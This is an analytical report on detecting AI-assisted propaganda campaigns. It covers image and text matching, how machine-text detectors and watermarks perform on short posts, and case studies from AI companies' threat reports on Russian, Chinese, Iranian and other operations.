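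The campaign distributes this material through more than 600 Telegram channels, as well as accounts on X, Bluesky and TikTok. There are only a few hundred pieces, so the same piece almost certainly appears in many places. Perceptual hashes should still link some of the accounts, even though AI made the original.

Connecting different images and videos that tell the same story is harder. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload Activity Update September 2024* (2024) gives an example from before the recent surge. After an American-donated F-16 fighter jet crashed in Ukraine, the operators emailed their targets a doctored photo of graffiti showing a smoking F-16. They also sent fake screenshots of Instagram posts by Fox News, the *New York Post* and CNN.

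Theme matching might not connect these pictures. In Chang's study, screenshots formed their own themes, so the fake Instagram posts would probably be grouped with other screenshots and the graffiti with other street art. To link them, a detector would have to read the text in the screenshots and recognise the plane in the graffiti. It could then describe both in words and compare the claims, as Gerard and colleagues did with posts from different platforms. This would also link the pictures to genuine news reports about the crash, so someone would still have to check which pictures were fake.

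The operation also repeats visual techniques across stories. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* reports that the campaign used counterfeit logos and branding, and the identities of more than 180 people and institutions. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025) attributes about 300 accounts to the campaign, based partly on AI voiceovers and stolen logos in videos, and on QR codes or puzzle pieces in images. It also considers when the accounts were created and whether suspected bots had interacted with them.

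None of these marks would be enough alone. People also share real Euronews clips, so a detector can't tell from the logo whether Euronews made the video. A combination of marks is more informative, but only after someone has studied the campaign and learned what to look for.

Platforms seem to be recognising the campaign's posts. X had removed 73% of the posts in ISD's sample from the second quarter of 2025, compared with 20% in the previous quarter, while TikTok and Bluesky had removed more than 90%. ISD suggests that the operation may have become predictable enough to trigger automatic moderation, or that platforms were investigating it more. ISD doesn't know how much the pictures contributed to the removals, because the campaign also used bots that reposted in obvious patterns. The sample includes only accounts that analysts could recognise, so it can't be used to estimate how many others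 escaped both the analysts and the platforms.

### How varied AI-made campaigns really are

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) also found a lot of repetition when they reviewed several AI-assisted operations in *Cheap Tricks*, a report for Graphika, a company that investigates influence campaigns. They concluded that AI had helped the operations produce more content faster, but that quality stayed low. Spamouflage, for example, has flooded platforms with identical videos and images. One AI-generated face appeared both as the profile picture of a supposed American on X and as the narrator of a video. Another network, Falsos Amigos, reused AI-made logos across platforms, and some of its thumbnails still displayed the logo of CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster whose articles the network was passing off as its own.

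More recent cases look similar. Sadek and Turner (2026), in *Pundit by Prompt*, identified more than 300 accounts and other assets that posted or promoted video and audio of AI personas commenting on world affairs, with recurring features. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes clusters of channels with AI presenters, AI-made visuals, similar profile pictures, and identical or nearly identical videos. The channels sought views, and DFRLab doesn't show that a state ran them, but they are further evidence that people who produce content cheaply often reuse it.

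However, repetition is one of the main things investigators look for, so these reports are less likely to include a campaign that gave every account its own well-made pictures.

The company Two Six Technologies trained classifiers to identify pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X and compared their activity from 2024 to 2026. It says operators are becoming more sophisticated, using AI to add visuals to their posts and changing their campaigns partly to avoid platforms' bot detection. Odessa Journal reports that visual content more than quadrupled in pro-Russian accounts and doubled in pro-Chinese ones, and that AI generated a significant portion of the images. This gives detectors more images to compare, but the figures don't measure how similar the images are.

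Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of theme matching on generated images. *TeleTwin*'s campaigns spread their claims through text and links, and the studies by Chang and by Elmas and colleagues didn't separate generated images from other pictures. A useful test would follow *TeleTwin*'s design but give each invented account its own images for the same narrative. Some of the real accounts should use image generators too, or the detector might only learn to recognise AI images. The test should also vary the generator and the format, because a detector that groups generated photos of empty shops may not connect them with a cartoon about the tram.

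## Detecting that a post was written by a language model

Machine-text detectors estimate whether a language model wrote a text. If they worked on short posts, the model's style could replace some of the evidence that investigators used to get from a campaign's repeated text.

### How detectors recognise machine text

Many detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then picking one, usually a likely one, so its text tends to contain fewer surprises than a person's. The detector runs the text through a model of its own and calculates the average surprisal:

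average surprisal = −(1 ÷ L) × sum of log p(word, given the words before it)

Here *L* is the number of words, and *p* is the probability that the detector's model gave each word. If every word in a four-word post had a probability of 0.5, the average would be 0.69. Replacing one word with another that had a probability of 0.01 would raise the average to 1.67. In a 100-word text, the same replacement would raise it only to 0.73. One slang word or unusual name can therefore change the result for a short post but hardly affects an essay.

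Text on some subjects is harder to predict, whoever writes it. The Binoculars method allows for this by using two models. It compares the surprisal of the text with the average surprisal the second model would assign if the first had generated the words.

This correction works badly on recent models that follow instructions, as Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026) found in *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*. They had five open-weight models write news, stories, encyclopedia text and answers to questions. Binoculars averaged an AUC of only 0.60, and Fast-DetectGPT, a similar method, averaged 0.59. Both did much better when a model simply continued a human's text without instructions. A new measure, which tracks how sharply a model's uncertainty rises and falls from word to word, reached 0.87. But Wang and colleagues didn't test social media posts, and every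 method they compared did worse on shorter texts.

Other detectors are classifiers trained to distinguish human-written text from model-written text, usually by fine-tuning an existing language model such as RoBERTa. A classifier can use any consistent difference between the two, including ones that nobody has thought to measure, but it may fail on text from generators that weren't in its training data.

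### Tests on GPT-4o and other 2024 models

Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, tested both kinds of detector on short political posts. They started with 11,000 tweets that people wrote before March 2022 on 11 divisive topics, including Brexit and climate change. They then used GPT and Llama models from 2024 to generate 505,159 posts on the same topics. In the condition they considered closest to a real campaign, the model wrote a tweet given only a topic and a stance.

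They also tuned the models, training them further on ordinary tweets so that their output would look more like the platform's. The table shows how often detectors and people classified posts correctly when the generator was GPT-4o. People wrote half the posts in the detector tests, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Judge | GPT-4o | GPT-4o tuned on tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on posts from the same model | 99.9% | 71.6% |
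| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Binoculars with its standard settings | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| People | 61.2% | 53.9% |

The human figures come from 250 online participants. No off-the-shelf tool scored above 61% on any of the tuned models.

Much of the classifier's success on untuned GPT-4o may have come from easy clues. The model's tweets were longer than people's and used far more emojis, and both differences almost disappeared after tuning. The classifier still picked up some differences, but 71.6% accuracy is a poor basis for accusing anyone. If its errors fell equally on both groups, it would wrongly flag about 28% of human posts.

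Even that figure depends on the platform having training posts from the campaign's own model. Classifiers trained on posts from untuned models scored only 50–56% on posts from tuned models. Posts from a closely related tuned model were a better but imperfect substitute. For one small Llama model, accuracy fell from 86.4% to 78.2% when the training posts came from a version tuned on more tweets from the same collection.

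Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) found somewhat more lasting differences in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*. They had nine open-weight models write one-sentence replies in the style of real users on X, Bluesky and Reddit. After they tried several ways to make the replies more human, trained classifiers were still right 70–80% of the time. Emotional tone remained a useful clue, and replies on X were the hardest to detect.

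Tuning made some of these models easier to detect, which seems to contradict Dawkins and colleagues. But Pagan and colleagues tuned models that were already imitating individual users from examples, so tuning had less room to improve the imitation. The two studies' accuracy figures are also fairly close, with Dawkins and colleagues' classifiers scoring 80–86% on tuned Llama models. Both studies suggest that a trained classifier can still find some traces of the model in a single post, but misjudges too many posts to be used alone.

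### Why TeleTwin's classifier did better

*TeleTwin* also tested style, separately from its search for coordinated channels. Antonakaki and Ioannidis trained a classifier on short sequences of characters, such as "ing", to separate posts by simulated Telegram channels from real posts by the same channels. It reached an AUC of 0.96 in both English and Russian. For comparison, a classifier trained to separate the real posts from the same channels' posts from earlier months reached 0.66. This was above the chance level of 0.5 because the older posts could not mention later events.

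This is consistent with the weak results on tuned GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-72B wrote *TeleTwin*'s posts from a prompt with some sample posts, without any tuning, and the classifier was trained on the same model's output. The comparable result from Dawkins and colleagues is therefore the 99.9% for untuned GPT-4o. Accuracy and AUC are also different scales. If a detector's scores for human and AI posts follow bell curves of equal width, an accuracy of 71.6% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.79.

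Subject matter may also account for some of the 0.96. The simulated channels wrote about Gaza and Iran much more often than the real ones, and a classifier that reads character sequences can easily learn place names. The posts came from simulated ordinary channels, so the test didn't measure whether a classifier could use style to distinguish the invented campaigns from real channels.

### Detectors and generators in 2026

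Detectors have improved considerably on long texts. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave language models one document at a time and asked who had written it, using 36,427 documents from 24 collections of essays, reviews, news, fiction and other writing. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, each recognised 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 human-written documents in English, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports a similarly low error rate for Pangram's previous version, which flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period. That version caught only 71% of AI-written texts in languages other than English.

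The documents in Desai and colleagues' study averaged 751 words, while a post on X often has fewer than 30. *SnapJudge* (2026), which tests detectors on mathematical writing, found Pangram 4 especially weak on short passages. No published study appears to have repeated Dawkins and colleagues' test with tuned 2026 models and 2026 detectors. We therefore can't infer from the near-perfect results on essays whether a platform could now recognise tweets written by tuned models.

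*Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on short posts. The researchers had two open-weight models imitate thousands of real Telegram and Reddit users in 17 languages. The AI-written messages averaged 136 characters. On single messages, three detectors that needed no training had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.68, while the best trained classifier reached 0.97. That classifier scored 0.99 on messages of more than 150 characters and 0.92 on those of up to 50, and did slightly better on text from the smaller model.

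When the researchers tried their classifiers on posts from a real 2023 Twitter botnet, the AUC fell to about 0.72. The botnet used a different model and mostly discussed cryptocurrency. Wrong labels may also explain part of the fall, since nobody knows whether ChatGPT wrote every post by those bots.

An investigator might also want to know which model wrote a set of posts, because accounts run by the same operator might use the same model. Desai and colleagues tested this with new stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For texts by eight other developers' models, the best detector, Claude Fable 5.2, was right only 35% of the time. The strongest detectors attributed nearly all texts by Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, to Claude. Fable named the exact model for only one of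 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. Even a correct answer would be weak evidence that the accounts share an operator, since unrelated people use the same models.

### Posts that give themselves away

Yang and Menczer (2023) discovered the botnet in Trokhymovych and colleagues' test because its operator was careless. For *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, they searched Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model", which ChatGPT often used when it refused a request. They found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts from October 2022 to April 2023. Some bots had apparently posted ChatGPT's refusals without anyone checking them.

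The phrase alone was a poor detector. Yang and Menczer examined 100 of the accounts and judged that 76% probably belonged to humans who were quoting or sharing ChatGPT's answers. But some of the suspicious accounts kept linking to the same three websites, one of which was fox8.news. The refusals led the researchers to the botnet, which they named "fox8", but they identified its 1,140 accounts by following the shared links, an ordinary content signal.

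The 1,205 collected posts each contained text revealing that a language model was writing for the bots. About 81% were refusals to produce harmful or negative material. Harmless requests rarely produce refusals, so this percentage doesn't mean that most of the botnet's output was abusive.

A refusal message left in a post can be strong evidence that a language model wrote it, but searching for these messages finds only operators who don't check their output. Yang and Menczer expected later botnets to stop making this mistake. They also suggested searching for other refusal phrases, which is still easy to try.

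### Combining many posts from one account

A weak detector can become much more useful if it examines many posts by the same account. Suppose it classifies each post correctly 60% of the time and its errors are independent. Over 100 posts, it would classify 60 correctly on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9. A majority of its verdicts would be correct about 97% of the time.

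The errors of a real detector aren't independent, because one model or one person usually wrote all the posts. If a model's style resembles human writing closely enough to fool the detector once, it will probably do so again. A rough correction gives the number of independent posts that would contain as much information:

effective number of posts = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here *n* is the actual number of posts, and *ρ* is the correlation between the detector's errors on any two of them. With 100 posts and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is about nine, and the chance of a correct majority falls from 97% to roughly 72%. Adding more posts barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed ten at that correlation.

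Trokhymovych and colleagues nevertheless found a large gain when they averaged the scores of each account's posts. On the fox8 data, the AUC of their best classifier for accounts was 0.99, up from 0.72 for single posts. With just 20 posts per account, the AUC was about 0.97.

This test was probably easier than a platform's task because the bots came from a single network that had revealed itself, and the human tweets were years older. Averaging an account's posts strengthens differences in subject and date as well as style. The researchers warn that their detectors may do much worse on today's more advanced bots.

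In 2023, Yang and Menczer tried averaging the scores of each account's posts, using a detector that OpenAI later withdrew. The method reached an F1 of 0.84 in a balanced test on the fox8 data. With the same cut-off, it labelled 815 of 1,986 random Twitter accounts as bots. Yang and Menczer checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, and only a few looked suspicious. Many had only one or two very short qualifying posts, and even "thank you" and "amen" scored above the cut-off.

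Requiring more posts would have removed some of these errors, but it can't protect a person whose normal style resembles a model's, because each new post would add evidence for the wrong conclusion. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) gives a reason to check for such patterns. An older detector flagged 1.9% of Reddit posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by other users. The gap is small and the detector dates from the time of GPT-2, so the result is weak evidence of how large the problem is with current tools. But if particular people account for many of the errors, averaging over each person's posts could lead to confident false accusations against them, even when the error rate per post is low.

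Averaging also works best when a model writes most of an account's posts. If a person runs the account and uses AI only for occasional campaign messages, the human-written posts will lower the average.

### Watermarks and provenance labels

A company that provides a language model can watermark its text by slightly changing how often the model uses certain words. Anyone who knows the pattern can then look for it. Suppose ordinary writers use words from a secret list half the time, while the watermarked model uses them 70% of the time. In a 200-word text, the model would use about 140 listed words. An ordinary writer would use about 100 and would almost never reach 140 by chance.

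In a 20-word post, the model would use about 14 listed words and an ordinary writer about 10. But roughly one ordinary post in 17 would contain at least 14, so a platform that flagged every such post would make far too many mistakes. Like other detectors, watermarks are less reliable on short posts and would work better if the platform combined several posts.

Yang and Menczer note that paraphrasing can make watermarks much harder to detect. Open-weight models present a more basic problem because anyone can download one, run it with software they control, and remove any watermark the developer built in.

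Provenance labels are records attached to a file that describe how someone made or edited it. They suit pictures and videos better than posts, because copying text into a post leaves the record behind. They also depend on whoever runs the generator to add them, and a person with an open-weight model can choose not to. A valid watermark or label can therefore be good evidence that AI made something, but the lack of one is very weak evidence that a human did.

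### What machine authorship can prove

Even a perfect detector would establish only that a model wrote the text. Many people now use AI for ordinary writing. Pangram flagged 770 of the 1,559 recent public peer reviews in Desai and colleagues' data, and *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports on the practice among applicants. Dawkins and colleagues point out that AI can help people write in a language they don't know well. A platform that treated AI writing as suspicious would put these users at particular risk of being wrongly suspected.

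Machine authorship becomes less useful for finding a campaign as AI use spreads among organic accounts. The table assumes that 100 of 10,000 accounts belong to a campaign, that all 100 use AI, and that the detector always correctly identifies whether AI wrote a post.

| Share of organic accounts that use AI | Organic accounts flagged | Campaign accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
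| 10% | 990 | 100 | 9% |
| 50% | 4,950 | 100 | 2% |

A better machine-text detector wouldn't improve these figures, because every organic account it flagged would really have used AI. It would also miss a campaign written by people, such as the Internet Research Agency's. Even if an investigator has linked a group of accounts, evidence that they all use AI doesn't show who runs them or whether their identities are false.

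Desai and colleagues also tested whether detectors could tell who had supplied a text's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 was right for 97% of a sample of 860 documents, including nearly all those in which a model had written or edited the prose but a person had supplied the ideas. This might help distinguish accounts that let a model decide what to say from people who use it as a writing aid. But it would not distinguish an operator who dictates the argument against the tram from the baker who asks a chatbot to tidy up a complaint about lost trade, because both supplied the ideas themselves.

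## Checking the methods against real campaigns that used AI

Real campaigns show how much operators actually vary their text, while invented ones show only how much a language model can vary it. The best-documented real case is a Russian-linked news site that copied its articles until September 2023 and then switched to AI, so researchers could compare the operation before and after the switch.

### One propaganda site before and after AI

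DC Weekly posed as an American news outlet. In December 2023 the BBC, working with Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, revealed that it belonged to a Russian influence operation. The site had helped spread more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. Members of the US Congress repeated one of them, that Zelenskyy had bought several luxury yachts. Most of the site's other articles were ordinary news, probably to make it look genuine.

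Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, collected almost everything on DC Weekly before the exposure and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Until 20 September, they could trace every article to another website, most often RT, the Russian state broadcaster, or The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site. DC Weekly had copied these articles word for word, sometimes replacing the original outlet's name with its own. From 20 September, a language model rewrote the articles, and more of them came from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the switch because the model left notes in a few articles. One article from the first day included a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

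After the switch, searching for snippets of the text found nothing. But the researchers could still often match an article to its source, because both contained the same facts, people and quotations, appeared on the same day and used the same pictures or videos. Searching for identical images would have worked as well as before.

These matches connect the site to its sources, not to other parts of the campaign, and honest news aggregators also rewrite other outlets' stories. The added slant is more distinctive. According to the leaked notes, the operators wanted articles that were cynical about the US government and NATO and that favoured Republicans and Donald Trump. A detector could in principle compare each article with its source and check whether the changes always slant the story the same way.

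Output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had been publishing less in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier months before those for comparison. They can't rule out that something else about the operation changed at the same time.

A wider range of topics would make a campaign harder to recognise by its themes. To measure the range, Wack and colleagues used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each article belongs to each group. They set it to find 28 topics and calculated the entropy of each article:

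H = −(sum over all topics of *p* × log *p*)

Here *p* is the share of the article that belongs to a topic. With natural logarithms, an article about one topic scores 0 and an article split evenly between two scores 0.69. The average rose from 0.29 before the switch to 0.45 after it. It also rose after the switch when the researchers used other numbers of topics.

They conclude that the site covered more topics, but the average only measures how mixed the individual articles were. A site with one article on each of 28 topics would score 0, and so would a site that covered only one topic. The wider choice of sources is better evidence that the site's coverage broadened overall.

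Some subjects also became more prominent. A classifier scored from 0 to 1 how well statements such as "The text mentions guns" fitted each article. The table gives the average scores for a month before the switch and a month after it.

| Statement concerns | June 2023 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| International news | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |

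The Hamas-led attack on Israel on 7 October explains some of the change, but coverage of guns and crime still rose after the researchers accounted for articles that mentioned Israel or Ukraine. The model may have contributed, since it also scored source articles for importance (a story about a threat to police officers got 75, for example) and the operators presumably republished those that scored well. The researchers don't know whether the operators intended the new mix of topics.

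AI replaced one set of themes with another. A classifier trained on the summer's articles would have faced unfamiliar subjects in the autumn, but the autumn articles also concentrated on particular subjects. After the exposure, several more sites appeared that posed as outlets in other American cities and used the same methods.

### Campaigns that posted many versions of one message

DC Weekly was a single website, but most content-based detection looks for groups of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its model Claude, and several of them ran groups of accounts.

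The simplest campaign was in Kenya, where one person used Claude to write posts in batches of exactly 50 and asked for them to look spontaneous. Many praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Claude varied the wording, but the posts shared hashtags such as #PowerReliefKE and made the same argument, which the operator had chosen before using Claude. The operator used the same template to advertise shops. Anthropic found the account after a tip from OpenAI, which had dealt with the activity on its own platform.

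Matching by meaning should link these posts, as it did for the reworded campaigns in *TeleTwin*, and matching by hashtag should link them too. But neither method would distinguish them from posts by real Kenyans who were glad about their electricity bills and used the same hashtags.

Two Chinese campaigns also used AI to write short comments in bulk. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) attributes the first to a team probably employed by a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. The team posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. It used the model to write comments and edit images, then posted them with links to genuine news stories. The links are a weak clue because anyone might share them. The hashtags are more useful because they included #capacityauction, which few people complaining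 about their bills would think to use, and #datacentersuccess, which is odd for a complaint about data centres.

The second campaign criticised American technology policy and tariffs. Its operators asked for cartoons that showed Donald Trump but never Xi Jinping. While investigating it, OpenAI connected it to other accounts on X posting variations of a false claim that ChatGPT users' data had been stolen. None of these accounts seemed to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the company had to link them to the campaign through their public activity. These accounts had repeatedly reposted the campaign's posts, and accounts from both groups had quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours of each other. One campaign account also shared images of the Philippine president that an earlier Chinese operation had used, but OpenAI considered this too little to prove a connection.

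Anthropic's largest publishing case involved about 70 fake local news sites, each with its own account on X, and more than 250 other accounts that commented on their articles. Anthropic traced the network to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from real news reports, sometimes slanting the same report in opposite political directions for different audiences.

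Even so, on 11 September 2025 several of the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) within three minutes of each other, with only the tone differing from region to region. The sites also shared hosting, and the operator had registered their domains within a ten-week period. Anthropic says it found the account through continuing investigations into influence operations in the region.

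Only 318 of the articles, or 3.6%, were about the DRC, and most of these supported its government. Anthropic suspects, but couldn't confirm, that a customer with a stake in the conflict paid for the work. If that is right, a detector that averages over everything a site publishes would find very little of the customer's message. About one article in 28 carried it, compared with one post in 11 in *TeleTwin*'s quiet campaigns, which were already hard to find. Still, the burst of near-copies would have stood out to anyone comparing the sites that day.

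The operators of the Malaysian campaign mostly used Claude to write software. Anthropic linked their election platform, which had about 1,000 fake accounts on X, to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul company that sold access to it. The operators used Claude to build dashboards for running the accounts and a system for targeting voters in all 222 constituencies. They also had Claude rewrite real Malaysian reports for Malaysia Pulse, a fake outlet that republished Russian and Chinese state media without naming them. Some of the accounts reposted the platform's material, and those posts can be compared for shared content. But one request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account, and views have no text or images to compare. Anthropic's internal detection systems found this operation.

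Other operators repeated images or phrases. Anthropic linked a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts to officials of the United Arab Emirates. On 4 June 2026, accounts on X posted near-identical graphics about the Muslim Brotherhood in Sudan under one hashtag, much as the TikTok networks and Operation Overload reused pictures. An operation aligned with the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition movement, mostly replaced the 2022 protest slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" with "Woman, Resistance, Freedom". That phrase would be as easy to count as "Cartier", but people who openly support the MEK presumably use it too. Anthropic uncovered both operations through its own investigations.

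None of these reports gives a detector's precision or recall, because the companies describe their cases with examples rather than a labelled set of posts. But Anthropic separately offers a full list of the 70 sites and their accounts, so researchers could test their methods on that network.

### Campaigns in which AI wrote little of the published material

Several operators used AI mainly for promotion or office work. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel. Operators very likely in Russia used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the institute on five platforms, and replies that typically asked strangers to follow it. The posts kept pointing to the same website and "sovereignty index", which praised Russia.

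OpenAI's models had not written the website's articles. The company checked 36 articles credited to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some with the wrong author. An ordinary text search could find such copies. Another article called the German government "the Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light, which suggests that the article was machine-translated from a Slavic language.

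OpenAI started by investigating the AI-written posts, which led it to the rest of the operation, so in this case using AI made the campaign easier to find. The company could not determine how the operators were related to a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, the institute has disputed press coverage of OpenAI's findings.

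The Russian operation that OpenAI reported in October 2026 used even less AI in public. It targeted Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there, and ran a supposed research platform called the Social Research Center. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use its models to make campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

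Local employees wrote much of the centre's research, apparently in good faith and without knowing that they worked for a Russian group. A machine-text detector would correctly label their work as human-written. Matching by meaning would not help much either, because the employees produced original work for one organisation rather than versions of one post for many accounts.

The operation also released forgeries. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the model helped create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, describes two of the recordings. In one, Ukraine's consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. In the other, an employee of Bolivia's state water company seemed to say that the government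 was about to cut off water to La Paz. Copies of a recording are easy to match, but the people who share them may believe the recording is real and have no part in the operation.

The operators' office work included reports that discussed wages, hiring and firing at the centre, so OpenAI concluded that the operators probably controlled it.

OpenAI disclosed an Iranian operation at the same time. It used seven fake journalists to pitch articles about the war between the United States and Iran, and placed almost 100 in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles, write the pitches and produce batches of comments in English and Persian. OpenAI counted the articles by their bylines, which used the same seven names. A detector that compares only the text of articles would miss this connection, and the wording could differ completely from one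 article to the next.

According to Antoniuk, OpenAI said both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and used AI to make parts of the work easier. Anthropic's report supports this for Iran, where three state-aligned institutions had Claude write operating manuals, plans for personas and schedules for spreading messages, as well as posts in several languages. These are apparently the propagandists who, as DiResta reported, drafted their doctrine with Claude. Using AI this way changes how an operation plans its work, but not necessarily how its posts look.

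### What AI companies can see

A social media platform sees a campaign's posts, while an AI company sees the requests that produced them. Anthropic notes that an AI company can see requests while operators are still choosing their targets and inventing personas, before they post anything.

Much of the repetition that a model removes from posts remains in these requests. Anthropic found operators reusing instruction files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. In Bangladesh, one person in Gaibandha District used a program to request 15 headlines, three false stories and 15 image descriptions at a time from Claude. The person rotated through 29 Claude accounts, but the requests kept the same format. In total, the person produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories supporting the Awami League, a party that has been out of power since 2024. A platform would have to work out whether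 50 reworded posts share a source, while the AI company has the single request that produced them.

The AI company also has its model's output, which makes exact matching useful again. If every account in a campaign posts a different version, an outsider comparing the accounts finds no identical text, but the company can search for each version. Four people who produced content for Russian state media used Claude to write and edit it, and Anthropic found a post on Sputnik Africa's X account that was identical to text Claude had written. Exact matching works less well when people edit the text first. RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, published headlines slightly different from Claude's.

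Once material leaves Anthropic's service, the company can trace it only through public posts, information from platforms and other people's reporting. It found videos on several channels that matched the Bangladeshi operation's output but could not identify every channel involved. The operation had probably sent its image descriptions to other companies' image generators, in which case no single AI company saw the whole process.

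An AI company can't see what operators do with a model they run on their own computers. OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025) describes CopyCop, a Russian network that used its own uncensored models, based on Meta's Llama 3, to write for more than 300 fake news sites. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that Chinese "cyber special operations" also rely heavily on locally run Chinese models. Only evidence from outside the model, such as the websites and their content, can expose these campaigns.

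Even the requests a company sees can be ambiguous. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says a meaningful share of the activity falls into a grey zone, where operators ask for translations, changes to code or a website. A propagandist and an angry customer could both ask a model to improve a complaint about electricity prices. The company needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as a request for 50 complaints from 50 invented people.

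Anthropic shares account names, domains and other identifiers with platforms and other AI companies. These can give platforms the first confirmed accounts they need to train a classifier, or a starting point for finding linked accounts. They would be most useful for campaigns whose posts have too little in common to attract attention.

### How far the campaigns reached

Both companies rate campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (content that stays in one community on one platform) to Category Six. The table gives the companies' own ratings.

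| Category | Campaigns |
|---|---|
| One | Kenyan posts about electricity; Chinese posts about technology and tariffs |
| Two | LKM's fake news sites; Malaysian election platform; MEK-aligned operation |
| Three | Iranian propaganda institutions; Bangladeshi fake news; UAE-directed accounts; Burke Institute (lower end) |
| Four | Russian operation in the Central African Republic; Iranian fake journalists |
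| Five | Russian research centre in Latin America |

For the two Chinese campaigns together, CyberScoop reports ratings of 1 and 2.

The campaigns with the highest ratings reached people through intermediaries. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write scripts and posts with pro-Russian and anti-French talking points for a radio station, which broadcast the operation's content daily. Anthropic learned of this from a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. The Iranian journalists reached the audiences of real outlets, including one with nearly two million Facebook followers, while the same operation's mass-generated comments attracted little attention. In Latin America, false claims spread far enough that journalists checked them and officials denied them.

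Content-based detection works best on large groups of accounts posting versions of one message, but the campaigns that relied most on such groups mostly stayed in the lowest two categories. A radio station or a research centre may achieve more with only a handful of accounts, which leaves a detector little to compare.

The ratings measure how far content travelled, not whether it changed anyone's mind, and outsiders can't check all the evidence behind them. Some figures come from the operators, who have a reason to exaggerate when they report to a superior. The Malaysian platform's dashboard, for example, counted millions of views for one official, a figure Anthropic could not verify. The companies have interests too. CyberScoop points out that OpenAI has sought funding to build data centres, so it is not a neutral party in a case about propaganda against data centres. It adds that OpenAI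 did not claim foreign propaganda was driving public opposition to them.

### Why the known cases may mislead

Nearly all these campaigns repeated something, but that doesn't show that nearly all AI-assisted campaigns do, because repetition makes a campaign easier to find. Suppose operators run 100 campaigns, half of them repetitive and half varied. If investigators expose 60% of the repetitive campaigns and 10% of the varied ones, they will expose 30 repetitive campaigns and five varied ones. About 86% of the known campaigns will then be repetitive, although only half of all the campaigns are.

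The study of Chinese-language accounts on X by Ichikawa and colleagues is the clearest case of this problem, because it identified coordinated accounts by their repeated wording. The researchers acknowledge that this method would have missed coordinated posts that AI had reworded, so their figure of 69% does not measure the share of all coordination that is crude.

Political claims made up 0.038% of the coordinated accounts' 495 million posts, or roughly 190,000. Political campaigns may have been rare in this part of X, or they may have varied their wording enough to escape the search. The study's results are consistent with both explanations. X had suspended all the accounts that mainly posted political claims, so an operator who wanted a lasting political campaign had a good reason to avoid crude copying.

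The spammers changed their wording over time. During a surge that began in May 2025, texts that had not appeared in April made up 78% of the posts. A list of known spam texts would soon have been out of date, but the accounts were still easy to link because they copied the new texts from each other.

Campaigns that AI companies discover through prompts are better evidence because finding them doesn't depend on how similar the public posts look. Two of Anthropic's nine cases began with tips, and the company found the others through its own detection systems and investigations. The Kenyan hashtags and the near-identical graphics about Sudan are therefore better evidence about AI-assisted campaigns in general than copied posts found by searching for copies.

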